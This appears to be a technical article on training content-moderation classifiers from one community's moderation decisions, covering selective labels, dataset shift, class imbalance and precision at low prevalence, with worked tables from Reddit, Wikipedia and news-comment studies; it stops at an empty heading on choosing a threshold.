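# Content moderation classifiers trained on one online community: biased samples, rare violations and few labels

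## How a community's moderation decisions become training data

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on a website. Some platforms pay staff to do it, while others leave most of it to volunteers, as Reddit does in its topic forums, called subreddits. There are more comments than people can read, so sites also use classifiers, which are programs that take the text of a comment and return a score for how likely it is to break the rules. A classifier learns from labels, which are recorded judgements on earlier comments, such as "removed" or "toxic".

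Those labels often come from a single community, meaning a group of users with its own space, topics and moderators. It may be one subreddit, one newspaper's comment section or the discussion pages of Wikipedia. A classifier trained on these labels learns that community's topics, standards and proportion of rule-breaking, along with whatever it learns about abuse in general. This can suit the community, whose moderators want a tool that follows their own rules. Problems arise when the data misrepresent even that community, or when someone uses the classifier elsewhere.

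### From a posted comment to a label

On Reddit, labeling usually starts when a user reports a comment or AutoModerator flags it. AutoModerator is a tool that checks comments against patterns the subreddit's moderators have written. The flagged comment goes into the moderation queue, where a moderator approves or removes it. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators about this queue in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, and most reported that they regularly left it to read the surrounding conversation, look up the user's history or check earlier decisions. A dataset that stores only the comment's text therefore lacks some of the information moderators used to decide.

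Each approval or removal goes into a moderation log. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied the logs of 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them, mostly political or controversial ones. The logs recorded 4.3 million actions over five years, 44% of them by bots. The paper describes one comment that AutoModerator removed because of a word filter, a human moderator restored, and another human moderator removed again. A training example needs one label, so Alipour and colleagues used the last action because it persisted on the site. This comment therefore counts as "removed".

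That convention hides a good deal of disagreement, since disputes of this kind account for about one in seven logged actions. It also determines many of the labels. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in 93% of those, a human approval directly followed the bot's removal. A dataset built on first actions would give many of these comments the opposite label.

Even an undisputed "removed" label may have little to do with the words of the comment. Almost 40% of the comments in these logs were there because moderators had put the whole conversation thread under review. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit, 86% of them posted by bots. Among the explanations with a known reason, more than half concerned the user's account and only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. Removals that come with an explanation are not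 a random sample of removals, so the 1% can't be used to estimate how much removed material is abusive. But Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), who read a sample of Reddit comments themselves for *Multilingual Content Moderation*, also found that most of the removed ones, about 72%, were not offensive. Some were advertisements, and others seemed to have been removed because they criticised the subreddit's purpose.

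Ye and colleagues had no access to moderation logs, so they saved comments from 56 subreddits as users posted them and later checked which ones moderators had removed. They had to save the text first because it is no longer visible once a comment is removed. This method produced 1.8 million labelled comments with little effort, but it labels every comment that no moderator looked at as acceptable.

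### From a score to a decision

A trained classifier gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the site must choose a threshold above which it acts. The system in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) uses two thresholds. It rejects comments above the upper one, accepts those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Moderators found the thresholds confusing but could say what share of comments they had time to check, for instance 20% a day, so the method looks for thresholds that leave them that share. Among the pairs that do, it favours those that let little abuse through, because moderators worried more about that than about rejecting a harmless comment.

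Precision is the share of flagged comments that are real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that it flags. *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources* (Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which these measures differ widely. The classifier was mBERT, a 2018 language model, trained further on moderators' decisions to predict which comments the Croatian newspaper *24sata* would block. The newspaper blocked 7.8% of its comments in 2019. For 10,000 comments, the error rates that Shekhar and colleagues measured work out as follows.

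| | Flagged by the classifier | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by moderators | 525 | 255 | 780 |
| Accepted by moderators | 1,338 | 7,882 | 9,220 |
| Total | 1,863 | 8,137 | 10,000 |

Recall is 525 out of 780, or 67%. The false positive rate is 1,338 out of 9,220, or 14.5%. Precision is 525 out of 1,863, or 28%, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. (Shekhar and colleagues give 27%, which is the result if 0.078 is the ratio of blocked to accepted comments rather than the blocked share of all comments.) The same classifier was right 76% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of blocked and accepted comments, but that figure doesn't show how often its flags are wrong when blocked comments are rare.

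Research papers often report two summary measures, F1 and AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores. In the table, F1 is 0.40 for violations and 0.91 for acceptable comments, so macro-F1 is about 0.65. AUC is the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random acceptable comment. It does not depend on a threshold, so a moderator cannot use it to work out how many flags will be wrong at the threshold the site uses.

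In all these figures, the moderators' decision counts as the correct label. If a moderator missed an insult and the classifier caught it, the catch appears in the table as a false positive.

### What "from one community" can mean

A single-community dataset can take its texts, its judges, or both from one community. Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's edits, are the best-known source of texts judged by outsiders. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) began with 63 million talk page comments from 2004 to 2015. The comments came from the pages' edit histories because editors usually delete personal attacks quickly, so the current pages would not include them.

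Wulczyn and colleagues found that only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments were attacks, too few to train a classifier well. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. At least ten paid crowdworkers who had passed a short test judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it was an attack. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

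A larger version of the dataset has labels for toxicity instead of attacks. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) count 15,362 toxic and 144,324 normal comments in it. Ten workers again labelled each comment, and the majority vote decided the label. "Toxic" covers rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a conversation. More than half of the comments are about Wikipedia matters such as editing and sources. The labels reflect the workers' standards, and Wikipedia's administrators influenced the data only through their blocks, which affected the choice of comments. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about the 4,053 people who labelled the attacks, and warned that these workers' idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

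In a subreddit's log, by contrast, both the texts and the judgements come from the community itself. The same is true of Gazzetta, the Greek sports portal whose 1.6 million comments Pavlopoulos and colleagues used. Two full-time moderators, with occasional help from journalists, had rejected about a third of them. Such labels are closer to the decisions a classifier is meant to make on the site, but each comment has only one, which doesn't show how close the decision was. With ten judgements per comment, a classifier can learn that seven readers in ten saw an attack, and Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on such shares also improved the prediction of the majority's view.

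Researchers can also take only the judges from one community, for instance by asking a forum's moderators to label comments from a dozen other sites. The training data would then cover a wide range of topics, all judged by a single standard. Separating the source of the comments from the source of the labels helps explain why a classifier fails in a new community. If it was trained on Wikipedia talk page comments labeled by crowd workers, the failure could plausibly come from unfamiliar topics or the crowd workers' standards, but not from Wikipedians' views on what counts as toxic.

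### Three ways in which communities differ

Statisticians describe such differences with probabilities. Let x be the text of a comment and y its label, with y = 1 for a violation. The data of a community c follow a distribution p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) describes what people write there and p(y|x) how likely a given text is to count as a violation. The same distribution also equals p(y)p(x|y), where p(y = 1) is the prevalence, the share of comments that break the rules, and p(x|y) describes what violations and acceptable comments look like.

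Covariate shift occurs when p(x) differs between datasets but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, one forum discusses football and another tax law, but both would remove the same insult.

Concept shift is a difference in p(y|x), so the same text gets a different judgement. Ye and colleagues give the example of medical advice, which r/askdocs allows and r/bodyweightfitness prohibits.

Prior shift is a difference in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, two forums could have the same kinds of insults and harmless talk, but insults make up 1% of comments in one and 10% in the other.

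Concept shift can also occur within one community. Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five annotators judge 1,500 of the site's comments again without such instructions, and the rejection rate fell from 29% to 22%. The comments were the same, so the difference came entirely from how they were judged, though some of it may be due to the change of judges rather than the stricter instructions.

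Real communities seldom differ in only one of these ways, partly because a difference in how common violations are also changes p(y|x). By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text is a violation equal p(x|1)/p(x|0) multiplied by the overall odds of a violation. Take a phrase that is 20 times as common in violations as in acceptable comments. Where 10% of comments break the rules, the odds are 20 × 10/90, and a comment with the phrase has a 69% chance of being a violation. Where 1% do, the odds are 20 × 1/99 and the chance is 17%, even though the standards are the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, therefore use the term "concept shift" only where p(x|y) changes as well.

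The effects of rules and topics are also hard to separate in practice. A forum that bans medical advice turns a common kind of comment into a violation, which raises the prevalence of violations, but users who know the rule may write about other things. A wave of advertising raises the number of violations without any rule change. It also changes what a typical violation looks like, so p(x|y) does not stay fixed as prior shift requires. The removal rates that Ye and colleagues found, from 0% to 21.74% across subreddits, probably reflect all of these effects, along with differences in how strictly moderators enforce the rules.

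The *24sata* table depends on such an assumption because it applies error rates from a balanced test set to a site with 7.8% violations. This is sound if only p(y) differs between the two. But the accepted comments in the test set came from articles that also had blocked comments. If comments under articles with no blocked comments are easier to recognise as harmless, the site's false positive rate is lower than 14.5%.

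The right correction depends on the type of shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that Bayes' theorem gives the corrected scores when only the prevalence has changed and the new prevalence is known. Concept shift is hard to adapt to because the relation between text and label has changed in an unknown way. It can also be hard to identify the type of shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which covers estimating how common each class is in new data, notes that under its assumptions prior shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of the communities or labels for some comments from the new one.

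### Why one source is so often all there is

The first obstacle to easing these difficulties by mixing data from many communities is access. Platforms rarely share the content they have moderated, for reasons of privacy, ethics and public relations, according to earlier research cited in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020). Public moderation logs exist only for subreddits whose moderators opt in. Collecting data from outside the platform is also still difficult. When Baker and Kadiyala (2026) released a general-purpose system for following Reddit posts and moderation actions in real time within the platform's rules, they knew of no other.

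Collecting new labels costs money. The Wikipedia attack data has ten judgements on each of 115,737 comments, more than 1.1 million in total, while a newspaper's moderators produce labels as a by-product of their existing work. For smaller languages, there may be no other labelled data to add. Shekhar and colleagues found no suitable public dataset in Croatian or Estonian, and concluded that each newspaper's own decisions were the only practical training material.

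Labelling can also hurt the people who do it. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, point to high rates of burnout, depression and post-traumatic stress among moderators who view toxic content every day. Creating new labels requires more people to read such material, which using an existing moderation log avoids.

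## Which comments receive a label

Moderators review only a small share of the comments people post, and a moderation log records decisions only for those, so researchers call the labels selective. User reports and word filters bring the most suspicious-looking comments to moderators' attention, which makes the reviewed comments far from a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to the evaluation data, which come from the same decision process that a new system is supposed to improve.

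In medicine, this problem is known as verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients with clear symptoms, the results can't show how often the illness occurs without clear symptoms. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical work to 1983 and the formal treatment in machine learning to 2017. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation, lending, hiring and policing among the affected fields.

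### Removed, approved and never reviewed

Moderators remove some comments, approve others, and never see the rest. Someone collecting data from outside can tell that a comment has disappeared, but approved and never-reviewed comments look the same because both are still online. Most datasets therefore have only two labels, "removed" and "still online", and treat the second as "acceptable".

On Reddit this assumption fails fairly often. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, looked for violations of eight norms that moderators enforce in nearly all of the most popular subreddits, such as the ban on personal attacks. Classifiers picked out suspicious comments, and crowd workers who had passed a test judged a sample of them. They estimated that 6.25% of the comments still online in 97 subreddits in 2016–17 broke at least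 one norm, and 4.28% in December 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of all violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. Some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments, so not all the violations left online were oversights.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) found large differences between communities in the share of personal attacks that moderators removed. In December 2022, that share was at most 10% in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the calculation counts every removed comment as an attack, and moderators in r/legaladvice remove many comments for being off topic.

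Missed violations do more than add noise to the labels. Let y = 1 if a comment x breaks the rules and r = 1 if a moderator reviews it. Assuming moderators judge correctly whatever they review, the dataset's label z is 1 only when both are 1, so

p(z = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) × p(r = 1 | x, y = 1).

A classifier trained on z estimates this product. If moderators review every kind of violation equally often, the scores are too low but still rank comments correctly, and a lower threshold solves the problem. If moderators review some kinds more often than others, the ranking is wrong too. In the 2016–17 data, moderators removed 34.5% of comments with pornographic links but only 4.1% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A classifier that reproduced these rates would give a comment certain to contain such a slur a score of 0.04, and would rank it below a comment with a 20% chance of containing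 a pornographic link, which would score 0.07.

### What moderators approve

Researchers can use public moderation logs to separate approved comments from those nobody reviewed. Samory (2021) did this in *On Positive Moderation Decisions* for 49 English-language subreddits, each with at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments. The study left out comments shorter than 50 characters and those on which moderators had taken conflicting actions.

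The approved comments contained more anger, swear words and sexual references than never-reviewed comments, and they scored higher for toxicity on Perspective, an automated scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. On most of these measures they fell between the never-reviewed and removed comments but closer to the removed ones, as one would expect if people report comments because of how they sound. Approved comments also had the highest user votes of the three groups and more complex sentences.

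Approved comments resembled removed comments less in subject matter. For each approved comment, Samory found the removed comment and the never-reviewed comment closest to it in meaning. In two thirds of the subreddits, the never-reviewed comments were, on average, closer to the approved ones than the removed comments were.

Samory then trained classifiers for each subreddit, using logistic regression on weighted word counts. The training and test sets had equal numbers from each class, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the median results.

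| Training data | Accuracy on removed vs never reviewed | Accuracy on removed vs approved | Recognised from the class missing in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed and never reviewed | 74% | 58% | 46% of approved comments |
| Removed and approved | 60% | 66% | 59% of never-reviewed comments |

The usual training data produced classifiers that would remove more than half of what moderators had approved. Eight points of the fall from 74% to 58% come from the task, since even classifiers trained on approved comments reached only 66%. The other eight come from training on the wrong kind of acceptable comment. Errors were more common on approved comments with swear words, sexual references or the word "you", but the measured features explained only a small part of the errors.

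Word counts ignore word order, and more recent models do better on comments that look bad but are acceptable. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected the 1,000 unmoderated posts from the social network Bluesky that were closest in meaning to posts the site had moderated. They judged these posts themselves and gave Google's Gemini 3.5 the site's policy to apply. The model correctly passed 87% of the acceptable posts (its recall), and 80% of the posts it passed were acceptable (its precision). Samory's test used moderators' approvals, which may be harder to predict than researchers' labels because moderators often look at the conversation and the user's history before they decide.

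### Substitutes for missing approvals

Few researchers can see which comments moderators approved. Samory therefore trained classifiers using five kinds of never-reviewed comments in place of approved ones, and tested how well each classifier distinguished removed comments from approved ones. The baseline classifier, trained with a random selection of never-reviewed comments, was 58% accurate and recognised 46% of approved comments.

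The two best substitutes were the comments with the lowest user votes, which raised the share of approved comments recognised to 54%, and the comments most similar to removed ones, which raised it to 53%. Training on the comments with the highest votes gave about the same accuracy as training on those with the lowest, but the classifiers recognised fewer approved comments. Comments by users who had had other comments removed gave lower accuracy than the baseline, and the most toxic never-reviewed comments gave the worst results.

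The best substitutes improved overall accuracy by only about one point, to 59%. The classes were of equal size, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, and a gain of eight points on approved comments implies a loss of roughly six on removed ones. Most of the improvement came from flagging fewer comments, which a higher threshold would also do.

Samory suggests that the most toxic comments failed as substitutes because many were violations that no moderator had seen. This fits the Bluesky data, in which Majumdar and colleagues judged 34.6% of the posts most similar to moderated ones to be violations, against 2.7% of a random sample. Using the similar posts as acceptable examples would mislabel about a third of them.

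### Removals with a publicly cited rule

Some datasets are filtered a second time, after moderators have chosen what to review. An influential example is NormVio, a collection of Reddit rule violations that Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) presented in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. It records which rule each removed comment broke, so researchers can use it to train classifiers to identify the rule.

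To find out which rule applied, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues searched the 500 most recent comments by each moderator of the 100,000 most popular subreddits for replies to removed comments. They kept the replies that gave a rule number or quoted a rule word for word. They then looked for the text of the removed comments in Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, but it lacked about 21,000 of the roughly 41,000 texts. This left 20,137 removed comments from about 3,200 subreddits. They added 31,875 unremoved comments from the same posts.

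The dataset therefore leaves out every violation that moderators removed silently, or with an explanation that didn't identify a rule. It also leaves out those that nobody reviewed and those that the archive missed. The archive probably missed the fastest removals most often, because it had to copy comments before they disappeared.

Moderators may well give no public reason for most removals. Alipour and colleagues found a reason they could interpret for only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in their moderation logs, or 16%, and a public reply takes more effort than a note in a log. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) point out that NormVio covers only cases that moderators thought worth justifying in public, and only a few of each community's rules. They built a second dataset from the public logs of Lemmy, a network similar to Reddit, but its acceptable comments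 are also a random sample of those that were still online.

The filter probably affects the mix of violations. In NormVio, 55% of the removed comments broke rules against incivility or hate speech. When Ye and colleagues followed comments as users posted them, about 28% of the removed ones were offensive. The two studies used different categories and subreddits, so the comparison is rough. But the difference is plausible, because moderators might explain a civility rule to a regular member and delete an advertisement without explanation.

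Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues checked for this bias in a pilot study. They compared moderators' replies that cited a rule with replies from which they had to infer it, and found nearly the same distribution of violation types. This is good evidence that requiring a rule number introduced little bias. The comparison can't show whether silent removals have a similar distribution, because both groups had a public reply. They also acknowledge that the unremoved comments may include violations that moderators missed.

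### Why measured recall can be too high

Selective labels also distort the test of a finished classifier. Suppose that a forum receives 10,000 comments in a month and 400 of them break its rules. Half of the violations are open insults and half are veiled ones. Users report 120 of the open insults but only 20 of the veiled ones, and moderators correctly remove everything reported. A classifier flags 90% of the open insults and 20% of the veiled ones, whether or not anyone has reported them. (All these numbers are invented.)

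| | All violations | Flagged by the classifier | Reported and removed | Removed and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 200 | 180 | 120 | 108 |
| Veiled insults | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 400 | 220 | 140 | 112 |

The forum can measure recall only on the 140 removed comments. The classifier flags 112 of them, so its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 220 out of 400, or 55%. Measured recall is too high because users mostly report open insults, which the classifier finds more easily than veiled ones. If they had reported 70 of each kind, the classifier would have flagged 63 open insults and 14 veiled ones, and measured recall would also have been 55% (77 out of 140). If they had mostly reported veiled insults, measured recall would have been too low.

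Measured precision, by contrast, is too low if every comment still online counts as acceptable. Suppose the classifier also flags 80 acceptable comments. Of the 300 comments it flags, 220 are violations, so its true precision is 73%. But 108 of those violations are still online and count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 112 out of 300, or 37%.

In an extreme real example, Bluesky's own moderation system had a recall of 100% on posts it had already labelled, because that set could not include any violations it had missed. On a random sample, Majumdar and colleagues measured a recall of 12%. That figure is imprecise because the sample contained only about 27 violations, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

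The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which comments to measure accuracy on, so a platform could choose a set that makes its system look good.

### What better labels cost

The most direct remedy is to have people judge a random sample of comments, including those nobody reported. The cost depends on how rare violations are. To estimate a prevalence p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, the number of comments needed is approximately

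n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 96 × (1 − p) / p.

Wei and colleagues calculate that a random sample needs 865 comments if the prevalence of violations is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. Park, Seering and Bernstein hired crowd workers who took about ten seconds per comment and earned $1.50 for every 30. At that speed, one person would need 26 hours to label 9,508 comments, and three judgements on each would cost about $1,400. Moderators who check the context would take longer. A volunteer team that added 20 random comments a day to its queue would need 16 months to label the same number.

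A random sample also provides few violations to train on, since 9,508 comments at a prevalence of 1% contain only about 95. Wulczyn and colleagues had the same problem on Wikipedia, so they added comments by blocked users. Only the random part of their data can be used to estimate how common attacks are.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels an audit needs. A classifier first sorts the comments into groups by score. People then label a random sample from each group, taking more comments from groups that mix violations with acceptable comments and fewer from groups where nearly all are alike. The estimate weights each group's violation rate by its share of all comments. A poor classifier makes the reduction in labels smaller but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply all the labels. Wei and colleagues estimated that this method would require 15% to 42% fewer labels in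 their six subreddits, with the number for r/legaladvice falling from 7,591 to 5,027.

The low-scoring groups need labels too, because they also contain violations. In one run of Park, Seering and Bernstein's calculation for r/videos, classifiers flagged 25% of the comments, and about 20% of those were violations. Only about 1% of the unflagged comments were violations, but there were three times as many unflagged comments as flagged ones. The overall violation rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%, and the unflagged comments contribute about an eighth of it.

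Saving the approvals takes less work, because moderators make these decisions anyway. When Samory collected the data, Reddit showed a subreddit's log only to its own moderators and kept it for 90 days. A team that wants to train on its approvals would have to save them, with the comments' text, before they disappear. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a stored log preserves comments that the people who wrote them may want forgotten, and sometimes other people's personal details. Samory therefore published only the comments' identification numbers.

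Approved comments can't fully replace never-reviewed comments in the training data. The classifiers trained on approved and removed comments recognised only 59% of never-reviewed comments as acceptable, so on a forum's full stream they would flag about four in ten comments that nobody had objected to. They are better suited to sorting the moderation queue, where every comment already looks suspicious. For the full stream, a site could use one classifier to select comments for review and a second to predict the moderators' decision. Samory mentions such cascades as a subject for future research.

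Hard negatives are acceptable examples that closely resemble violations. Having a program select them without anyone checking takes almost no work, but some of the selections will be violations mislabelled as acceptable, as happened on Bluesky. Checking them takes as much work per comment as a random audit and finds far more violations. A thousand similar posts contained 346 violations, while a thousand random ones contained about 27. These extra violations are useful for training but are a poor basis for estimating prevalence, because the program selected posts for their resemblance to violations.

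Reweighting needs no new labels. It counts each reviewed violation as 1/q violations, where q is the chance that moderators review one like it. In the forum example, q is 0.6 for open insults and 0.1 for veiled ones. The 108 flagged open insults then count as 180 and the 4 veiled ones as 40, which gives the true recall of 55%. But the forum would need an audit to learn q. If users never report some kind of violation, there are also no reviewed examples of it to reweight.

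De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when labels are selective, even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. They propose adding labels where experts decide consistently. This is harder to do in moderation, where about one in seven logged actions is part of a dispute.

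## Class imbalance: when violations are rare

Most comments break no rules, so a classifier has few violations to learn from and many chances to flag something harmless. The class ratio, the proportion of violations to acceptable comments in a dataset, can differ from the prevalence of violations in the community because the people who build the dataset can change the ratio. For example, a dataset may contain equal numbers of both even though only one in a hundred of the community's comments breaks the rules.

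Dataset builders usually raise the share of violations. In the Wikipedia data of Wulczyn and colleagues, including comments by blocked users raised the share of attacks from 0.9% to 11.7%. Park, Seering and Bernstein trained their subreddit classifiers on equal numbers of removed and unmoderated comments to give both classes the same priority. Vidgen and Derczynski found that abusive content made up an average of 36.7% of each public abuse dataset, ranging from 1% to 100% across 63 datasets. They estimated that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online content, depending on the community.

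There is a good argument for enriching the data, because a dataset with little abuse also has little variety of abuse, and a classifier may memorise the few examples it has. But testing on the same enriched data can make a classifier look better than it is. If 70% of a test set is hate speech, a program that flags everything has a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%.

A dataset can contain few violations and still be unrepresentative. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) describes 24,802 tweets, all containing terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary. Only 5% of them were labelled as hate speech by a majority of coders. Because the tweets were selected for those terms, that figure can't be used as the prevalence of hate speech on Twitter.

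### Measured prevalences

Three further studies add to the figures for Wikipedia and Reddit. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled random tweets from a single day. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories by combining classifier scores with crowd workers' labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sampled prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models.

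| Place and date | Kind of violation | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages, 2004–2015 | Personal attacks | 0.9% | Wulczyn and colleagues |
| 97 subreddits, 2016–17 | Breaches of eight common norms, among comments still online | 6.25% | Park, Seering and Bernstein |
| 97 subreddits, December 2020 | The same | 4.28% | Park, Seering and Bernstein |
| News comments on Reddit, 2022 | Toxic comments | 7.75% | Wu and Resnick |
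| News comments on Twitter/X, 2022 | Toxic comments | 9.39% | Wu and Resnick |
| News comments on YouTube, 2022 | Toxic comments | 12.93% | Wu and Resnick |
| Twitter, 21 September 2022 | Hate speech | 0.7% | Tonneau and colleagues |
| Prompts to OpenAI's models, reported in 2022 | Self-harm | 0.04% | Markov and colleagues |
| Prompts to OpenAI's models, reported in 2022 | Hateful threats | 0.017% | Markov and colleagues |

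Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. "Toxic" comments include merely rude ones, while hate speech must attack people for belonging to a group. The Reddit figures exclude breaches of each subreddit's own rules, so the share of comments that moderators would want to remove may be higher.

Rates also differ between communities on the same platform. In 2016–17, the average across the 97 subreddits was 4.9% of comments, but the estimates ranged from 0.90% in r/AskHistorians to 14.46% in r/politics. Subreddits with more moderators per comment tended to have fewer violations still online.

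### What a low prevalence does to precision

Suppose users post 100,000 comments, 1% of which break the rules, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 violations and 9,900 of the 99,000 acceptable comments. Its precision is 800 out of 10,700, or 7.5%, so a moderator has to read about 13 flagged comments to find one violation.

On a balanced test set with 1,000 comments of each kind, the same classifier flags 800 violations and 100 acceptable comments, so its precision is 89%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but the community has 99 times as many acceptable comments per violation as the test set.

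Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative. The classifier is right about 89,900 of the 100,000 comments, an accuracy of 89.9%, while a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate even though it misses every violation.

With R for recall, F for the false positive rate and π for prevalence, the general formula is

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

For a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, it gives the following values.

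| Prevalence | Precision | Flagged comments to read per violation found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 126 |

A classifier with these error rates would therefore have a precision of about 58% in r/politics and 7% in r/AskHistorians, at the prevalences estimated for 2016–17. In practice, its error rates would probably differ between the two subreddits too.

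When violations are rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. At 1% prevalence, perfect recall would raise precision in the example only from 7.5% to 9.2%. To make half of the flags correct at the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%. Some classifiers reach such rates on easier tasks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.82% for a spam filter based on the language model BERT, and a precision of 86% when 5% of messages are spam. At 1% spam, the same error rates would give a precision of about 55%.

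The 2016 Wikipedia classifier had a false positive rate of only 0.34% on random comments, at a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall. But precision and recall were both 63%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. Its AUC was still about 0.97 on development data, which included the comments by blocked users.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity in communities devoted to a genre of romance games, shows how accuracy can mislead. On Reddit comments, COLD, a detector developed for Chinese text, had 95% accuracy but zero recall. The Perspective API had a lower accuracy of 93%, but it found 39% of the toxic comments, with a precision of 25%. Ranking the two by macro-F1 is more sensible, since Perspective scored 0.63 and COLD 0.49.

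The same problem affects checks on human labellers. Markov and colleagues found that overall agreement between labellers and auditors could look high merely because nearly all the content was acceptable. So for each category, they audited ten samples labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%, and calculated F1 on those.

### Oversampling, undersampling and class weights

Training usually minimises the sum of a loss over all examples. For a classifier, the loss on one comment is commonly −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If 99% of the comments are acceptable, they account for most of the sum, and a model can make the sum fairly small by giving nearly every comment a low violation score. Few scores then exceed 0.5, the usual default threshold, so recall is poor.

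Low scores can be correct where violations are rare, because a comment that looks somewhat suspicious may still be more likely to be acceptable than not. The model might rank comments well and only need a lower threshold. Having only a handful of violations is a different problem, because the training data may not include some kinds of abuse, and changing the class ratio doesn't add new examples.

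Random oversampling copies violations until the classes have the desired ratio. With 1,000 violations and 99,000 acceptable comments, balancing the dataset means including each violation 99 times. This loses no information, but *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical prediction models, warns that repeating identical examples can lead to overfitting. A moderation model may learn the exact wording of those 1,000 violations.

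Random undersampling discards acceptable comments instead. In the example, it would keep 1,000 and discard 98,000. Training becomes faster, but the model is trained on far less of the community's ordinary conversation. The discarded comments include unusual ones, and the model might later flag similar comments by mistake.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new minority examples rather than copies. It represents each example as a list of numbers, picks a violation and one of its nearest neighbours among the other violations, and creates a point between them. This suits measurements such as blood pressure better than text, because a point halfway between two insults may not correspond to any sentence a person would write.

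Class weights multiply the loss on each comment by a number that depends on its class. A common choice for the weight of class i is N / (C × Nᵢ), where N is the number of examples, C the number of classes and Nᵢ the number of examples in class i. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) applies this formula to 72,771 comments, of which 13,097 are toxic. The weights are 2.78 for toxic comments and 0.61 for the others, so a mistake on a toxic comment counts about 4.6 times as much. The two classes then have equal total weight, much as they would after oversampling, but no comments are copied or removed.

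### Focal loss

Focal loss also takes into account how difficult each comment is for the model. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced it for finding objects in images, where a huge number of easy background regions can overwhelm training. The loss on one example is

−α (1 − pₜ)^γ log pₜ,

where α is an optional class weight and γ controls how strongly the loss favours hard examples. If γ is 0, only the weighted loss remains.

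With γ = 2 and no class weight, focal loss multiplies a comment's loss by 0.01 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and by 0.81 if it gives the correct class 0.1. The second comment's loss is then about 1,770 times as large as the first's, up from about 22 times. Thousands of obviously harmless comments therefore have little influence, and training concentrates on the comments the model gets wrong.

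Focal loss can amplify labelling errors in moderation logs. If a dataset labels every unreviewed comment as acceptable, an insult that nobody reported looks like a hard acceptable example. Focal loss would give this wrong label more influence than an ordinary harmless comment, because the formula treats difficult and mislabelled comments the same way.

### Choosing a threshold

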